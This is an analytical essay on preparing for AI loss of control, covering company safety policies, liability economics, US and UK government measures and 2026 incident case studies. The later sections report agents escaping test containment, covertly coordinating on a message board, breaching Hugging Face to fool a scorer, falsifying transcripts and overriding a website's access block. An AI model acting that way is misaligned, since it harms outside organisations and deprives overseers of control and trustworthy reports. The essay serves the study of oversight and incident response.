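Version 3 also removed Anthropic's promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It may seldom have such a lead, since the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The condition also gives a cautious company a reason to race, because it must get ahead before it can pause.

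Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier, less dramatic change. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

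Karnofsky defends such revisions by comparing the companies' commitments to the first release of a software product, which people try out, find faults in and improve. He suggests that critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their frameworks and answer the open questions. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.) His argument works well for a company that rewrites a test because the old one measured the wrong thing, but it doesn't cover a company that drops a promise because its rivals won't make the same one. That company has learned something about its market, but the danger is as large as before.

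Sometimes the rules do restrain a company. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing a Bloomberg report, recounts that Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release anyway, and after nearly a week of tests the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. This counts in favour of the company, though a week is a short delay, and nobody knows what Amodei would have done if the tests had gone badly and a rival had been about to release something similar.

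Outsiders have trouble checking even simple facts about a company's preparations. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

A company that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to hold back alone. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a joint approach in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause related work if any model fails. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, provided that every developer joins and complies.

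*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the most prominent endorsement of the idea from inside the industry. Amodei wrote the essay in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would try to do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

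Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give embedded outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He noted that parts of the second raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

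The essay answers the complaint that companies won't admit the danger, and it concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. It addresses the conflict of interest less fully. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel, since rich companies could afford to comply with regulation and newcomers could not. Amodei's later proposal for a law partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the full burden as soon as it became a serious competitor. These objections are a reason for someone else to set the pace, though they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

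It is also unclear how anyone would check that a rival had slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts the plan with the arms-control talks Amodei takes as a model. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions. The article also cites a preprint that treats the race as a game between two players. If both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, better verification can help. If the player who is behind would use the pause to catch up, the leader needs another way to restrain it, and Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China.

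### The six-week delay

Anthropic went beyond proposals by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and will be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

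Anthropic is using the time for work that serves as both preparation and prevention. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which is reassuring, though it is worrying that there were so many.

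The delay is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Anthropic accepted it 11 days after its stock-market debut, although no rival was bound to do the same and none of its own rules clearly required it. The financial cost is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the essay appeared on Monday night, in which case the news can't explain the rise.

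Six weeks is also short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a year is almost nine times as long as this delay. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company made no progress for six weeks and kept up that speed for the other 46, its models would still improve about 77% more on these tasks in a year than at the old pace.

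Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a second voluntary measure: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. For the whole industry, Amodei proposes a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company can therefore shorten the 14 days whenever it likes, and it alone decides in January whether its safety work has gone well enough.

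Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a delay at Anthropic would not have stopped them.

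## The case for governments leading

Anthropic could delay its own model, but it had no way of delaying anyone else's. People who want governments to lead the preparations start from limits like this one. A government that leads decides what has to be ready, checks that it is ready and takes charge in an emergency, though companies may still do much of the work. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Most of the harm from a loss of control would fall on people outside the company responsible.
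2. The company's own losses stop at what it owns, so it will spend too little on avoiding the rest.
3. Only a state can compel companies to act and direct power grids, telephone networks and hospitals.
4. Decisions that impose large costs on the public need public authority.
5. Only states can make binding agreements with other states.

The claims about harm and assets are predictions about what companies will leave undone, and the other claims are about powers and standing that companies lack. None of them shows that a government would lead preparation well, and most of the objections are about whether it would.

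### Who pays when control fails

Economists call harm that one party's activity imposes on others an externality. A company that trains a powerful model keeps the revenue if all goes well, but strangers bear most of the damage if the model gets out of control. In the invented weekend incident, the university had to clean up after a logistics company's agent, though it had never agreed to the risk and would have gained nothing if the agent had worked. Preparation has the reverse problem, because a developer that rehearses cutting off a runaway agent also protects its rivals and people who have never used its products, none of whom pay for the rehearsal.

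The usual legal remedy is liability. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes should take as much care as if the harm were its own. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why this fails when a company is judgement-proof, meaning that it can't pay in full what it owes for the harm. In his example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

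The core of the model fits in two lines. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, L the harm an accident would do, and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × L

A company that is liable for all the harm, and cares only about its average return, instead minimises

x + p(x) × y

If a company's assets are smaller than the loss an accident would cause, each dollar spent on precautions saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little. If its assets are small enough, it takes no precautions at all.

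Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a $10 billion safety measure would halve that chance.

| | Most it can lose | Average gain from the measure | Gain minus the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $25 billion | +$15 billion |
| The company | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |

The company declines. Agreeing would cost its shareholders $7.5 billion on average, so even managers who aren't reckless could refuse. The measure would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $2 trillion.

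This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the measure, the company could spend $10 billion and owe nothing, or skip the measure and accept a 1% chance of losing everything, which costs $5 billion on average. This company would still skip the measure, but any company worth more than $1 trillion would comply. As Shavell found more generally, negligence rules make the problem less severe. But a court can only enforce a standard of care that somebody has worked out, and it is hard to work one out for a kind of accident that has never happened.

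The company may also train a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Suppose it adopted the measure and expected to earn $20 billion from the model after that expense. The remaining 0.5% chance of disaster is an expected loss to society of $25 billion, so the world would be better off without the model unless users gain at least $5 billion beyond what they pay. The company bears only $2.5 billion of that expected loss, so it goes ahead.

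The example leaves out the harm that executives themselves could suffer. A chief executive who thinks his model might kill his own children has more at stake than his shares, and this may explain some of the caution that AI companies have shown. He has less reason for caution if he expects a rival to build the same model anyway, or if a disaster would do trillions of dollars of damage but leave him alive. Preparation is most likely to work for that kind of disaster.

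### How far insurance would help

Insurance could add to the money available for compensation. A fair premium for the full $5 trillion would be $50 billion, or 1% of that sum. But nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that the company would never have to pay for, so it has little reason to buy the policy unless the law requires it.

If the law does, the result depends on whether the insurer can check that the company has adopted the measure. An insurer that can check will halve the premium to $25 billion when the company has adopted it. The company then saves $25 billion by spending $10 billion, so insurance fully restores its incentive to take care. An insurer that can't check will charge the same premium either way. The company then has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own $500 billion. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements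 and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) also concludes that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens the incentive when they can't.

AI developers fall somewhere in between. In the 1986 paper, Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, with the quality of staff training at a nuclear plant, which the insurer may be unable to judge. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer has a working off switch and somebody on call at night, but not that a model won't misbehave when it has the chance, because tests can't reliably rule that out.

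The other obstacle is the size of the damage, because an insurer that cannot pay $5 trillion is also judgement-proof. If the law required only $1 trillion of cover, the insurer and the company would together stand to lose $1.5 trillion. Even with perfect inspection, the measure would then be worth $7.5 billion to the company, which is still less than it costs. Insurance therefore looks more useful for damage in the billions, where insurers could pay the claims and would have reason to inspect their customers.

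Compulsory insurance would require a law, as would the other remedies Shavell considers. Governments could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that would shut out those able to pay for the average harm, though not for the worst case. They could extend liability to shareholders, or threaten managers with prison. They could also regulate safety directly, which works even on a company with no assets because the company has to act before any harm occurs. However, direct regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what to require, and companies that follow the rules can still take on too many risky projects.

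### Powers and public authority

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can compel an AI company to act. After people found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organisations. The government lifted the restrictions four days after that, though limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

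No other company could have forced Anthropic to switch the models off. But the government used its power over exports, which might not apply to a system running out of control inside the United States. It also relied on Anthropic to carry out the order, and such an order would achieve little if the developer had already lost control of its system. The state's more distinctive power is over organizations that do not take instructions from an AI developer, such as hosting companies, network operators, power stations and hospitals.

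Some emergency decisions also require public authority. Suppose the only way to stop an AI agent is to disconnect a data centre that also handles ambulance calls. People may die whether or not it is disconnected. A duty manager at a cloud company has no right to make that choice for a city. A minister may not choose better, but parliament can question her and voters can remove her. The same reasoning applies before an emergency, because a company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe imposes that risk on people without asking them.

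Many in the industry accept that governments should lead, at least in public. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should be developed "through democratic institutions". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, goes further, saying AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". A government could misuse emergency powers over AI against its opponents, but that is a reason to limit those powers by law rather than leave them with companies.

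### The United States

American policy so far gives companies most of the responsibility and leaves participation up to them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find and repair software flaws, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

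The order makes participation voluntary for developers and bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to justify compulsory licensing. It also covers only part of the problem. A test of hacking ability could show that a model can break into a hospital's computers, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The enforcement section applies to people who use AI to commit crimes, not to systems that act against their developers' instructions.

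After the summer's incidents, the White House turned to the companies again. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment and ensures they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

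This is a sensible description of what a careful developer should do, but it provides little public oversight because the company runs every layer itself or hires those who do. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* adds that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories accept that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

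The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, might lead to a larger role for the state. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times reports that it will examine risks to energy, transport, finance, agriculture, water and the emergency services, and consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due in early 2027. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the president's science council to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", which is the closest any of these federal initiatives comes to addressing loss of control.

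The Justice Department also set up its own task force in November. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, says its job is to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. That is a different problem from an AI system that nobody controls.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has put more money and political attention into loss of control, though it has not given its specialists much power. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models and advises ministers. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute had advised him AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". In its letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,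 the institute warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham responded with several measures, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also proposed four international guardrails:

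- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

For now he is asking the companies to cooperate, as Trump is. His announcement included no new powers for the institute.

By WSOC-TV's figures, the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year, eight times as much as its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Relative to national output, Britain spends about 60 times as much, since the American economy is seven or eight times as large. Still, Anthropic raised around a thousand times the British institute's yearly budget in its November share sale. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber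 defence, but this must also pay for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can go to the institute.

### Whether governments are up to it

The most serious objection to governments leading is that they lack expertise. A regulator adds little if it has to ask a company what its model can do and then ask the same company whether the answer is adequate. With $10 million a year, the American institute can't hire many people whom AI companies also want. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a further difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares regularly meet policymakers who assume that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix the problem, so each group may be leaving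 the preparation to the other.

Money can solve part of this, as the British institute shows, and a law can require developers to give outsiders access. Much of the state's work needs little knowledge of AI. A health ministry doesn't have to understand how a model works to make sure that hospitals can run on paper for a week. But governments don't always do the ordinary work well either. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had to take some services offline after an attack that Burnham believes AI tools made possible. His government is bringing in tougher cybersecurity rules for health, energy and water companies, but it has promised only to review whether the same rules should apply to government services.

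Governments are also slow. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He accepts that the world can't wait that long to act, and his institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that a government can move much faster when it already has a legal power and a company ready to comply. Even then the process looked improvised. Slaughter and May report that the treasury secretary was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. A government could easily fix that by choosing a contact in advance. It would still be slower than an operator, so it can set the rules for an emergency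 stop but can't be the first to carry one out.

Elections make public policy unstable. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, then introduced a voluntary review of new models 17 months later, which PPC Land described as coming full circle. If a president sets up an emergency team by executive order, the next can abolish it. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Company policies are hardly more stable. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause within three years of making it. A law is harder to undo than an executive order or a company policy, but Congress had failed to agree on one before the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses.

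Governments may also want to win the AI race, which would give them the same conflict of interest as the developers. Trump nearly signed his order in May but held it back over concerns that it would obstruct innovation. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. He said the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A government that thinks this way might prepare well for an attack by a foreign AI system but poorly for an accident in an American one.

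In a democracy, voters can push back, and American voters seem more worried about control of AI than about the AI race. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers don't show that people trust the government to do the job well. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better on the subject. Americans also distrust the companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء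 الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report.

Voters can't correct everything, because the externality argument applies to states too. If an American model caused a global disaster, most of the victims would be foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, while the benefits of leading the race would go largely to Americans. A national government takes account of more of the harm than a company does, but still leaves much of it out. Competing governments have no higher authority to overrule them, as companies do, so they would have to bind themselves by agreement. Burnham's compact is an attempt at this, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and without the United States the compact would leave out the government with direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

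## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about readiness

Both arguments depend partly on whether developers notice trouble first and stop it quickly, and whether governments hear of it in time to act. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations, and the dates of those incidents can be used to check both points.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software from a server inside OpenAI's network. A research model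 that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the software server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

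On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it twice. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

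Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely concedes this and writes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had also relaxed containment before it understood what it was containing, which is the mistake Gruetzemacher warns about.

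The main events after that, in universal time and mostly from OpenAI's report, were these:

- 8 July: Agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server.
- 9 July: Agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and later used it as a base.
- 11 July, a Saturday: Agents entered the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve the public.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off their access, according to the blogger Dubach.
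- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already told law enforcement.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and informed Hugging Face.
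- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

The attack was far larger than a human team could have managed in the time. Hugging Face's investigators identified about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to a technical account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or data sets.

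### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI identified its agents partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network that was separate from the agents' route to Hugging Face. During the cleanup, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own network, the company might have continued to think it was a possible victim.

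In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the alert, but OpenAI connected the activity to the breach only by comparing evidence with the victim. As The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out, five days separated the two companies' announcements, and during that time law enforcement had a report of a crime but no suspect. OpenAI's account of its response describes contacts with the companies involved but does not mention notifying any government.

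After OpenAI learned what the model had done, it took nine days to shut down the last copy. The company began halting the ExploitGym runs soon after it looked into the alert, and in the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI ended training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found one more saved version from the same family still running on computers the company controlled, and shut that down too.

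Hugging Face was better prepared in one respect. AI tools that sort its security alerts detected the intrusion, and other AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But safeguards on the commercial models its staff tried first blocked their requests, because the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

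### What the reviews found

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour largely to tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had made the research model unusually persistent, and some exercises had rewarded it for getting round the rules.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and the research group Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first statement had described agents trying to steal the answers. Many agents had already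 worked out the string they needed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The two reviews seem to differ on whether the agents' records can be trusted, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on such records in an emergency. Wijk and colleagues report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the transcript. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements may refer to different records, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

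OpenAI also reports that its ordinary product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are plausible, but they come from the company and benefit from hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The people who received the June alert correctly identified the source but let the test continue.

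The independent review did not cover how well OpenAI responded. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on data the company supplied. There was so much data that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

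A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations into root causes and expects they could take weeks or months. For now, Hugging Face's records support the dates of the attack, but the evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed things is mostly OpenAI's own account.

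### The Medicare portal

The search for similar behaviour after the July breach turned up an earlier case. In June, an OpenAI agent working on an internal test was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, blocked access to some of the information. The agent got around the block and read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

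Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament, that show how the delay unfolded. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing what the company calls billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening.

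The website closed 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach, and at least 29 more to send the email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a company that reports every suspicion will raise many false alarms. But OpenAI could have told the agency in August that it had found something and was still checking.

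The agency was responsible for the last five days of the delay, and communication within the government was slow after that. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. When a minister's representative asked whether anyone had contacted the institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity said his staff had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. The representative suggested contacting the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

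The agency was right about the damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also called the impact relatively minor. But the agency's rating measured what the intruder had taken. Because the intruder was an AI agent that had overridden a refusal, it would have been more useful to ask what else the same system might do. Officials trained to rate cybersecurity incidents by damage will tend to give such an event the lowest priority.

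The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September and set up a taskforce. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI now promises to immediately notify those affected and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory breach reporting.

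### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic had this problem too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

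OpenAI's next known failure came on 20 September, two months after it had begun tightening its controls. An agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

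After the July breach, OpenAI shut down the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. The halt was much broader in August, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. No government ordered any of these pauses, so a developer can evidently stop valuable work when it decides to. But every pause followed a failure, and OpenAI chose when to resume.

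### Comparing the cases

The table counts days from the first known break-in or breach of limits. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July, when the agents entered its public-facing systems.

| Case | Who detected it | Days until the developer knew | Days until the affected party knew | Days until a government knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 | 2 at most | 5 at most, from Hugging Face | Many agents' runs had ended; Hugging Face cut off the rest |
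| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 at most | 83 to the email, 84 until staff saw it | The same, since the affected party was a government agency | Unknown |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Unknown | 5 at most | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI stopped the training run |

Four rows with this many gaps can't support an average. They also leave out incidents that companies never noticed or disclosed, so the usual delay may be longer than the known cases suggest. However, most of these incidents happened in testing or training, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI reports that its standard product set-up can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test. The figures may therefore overstate the danger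 from ordinary products, but they apply to a company's most advanced models, which it tests before anyone else can use them.

None of these cases was a loss of control in the sense of the International AI Safety Report, because the companies could regain control without prohibitive effort or damage. There is a stronger case for counting the Hugging Face breach under Uuk and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether a developer can still predict and steer its system. The agents were pursuing test scores, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have reason to hide from people. Identifying these agents took nine days even though they were hardly hiding from their developer's staff, so identifying a system that was hiding could take longer.

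OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot." One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it might be the last one people get. The cases themselves can't show whether that is true.

### What developers knew, and when

The incidents only partly support the claim that builders learn first. OpenAI had evidence that agents were reaching the internet and exchanging forbidden messages more than six weeks before those agents entered Hugging Face's systems, when no outsider could have known. Yet Hugging Face recognised the attack a week before OpenAI did. OpenAI's problem was that the staff who saw the message board in May and June were not the leaders who had to decide in July whether the tests could safely resume. OpenAI plans to specify in advance which behaviour requires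 escalation and who may stop the work, which addresses this problem more directly than new research would.

The Hugging Face case shows why an operator would need to stop a system within minutes. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator control over several groups of servers. An operator that met OpenAI's new one-hour target could have interrupted them. In July OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know that it should. Hugging Face could protect its own machines but could not stop the agents, which continued attacking OpenAI's network for another six days.

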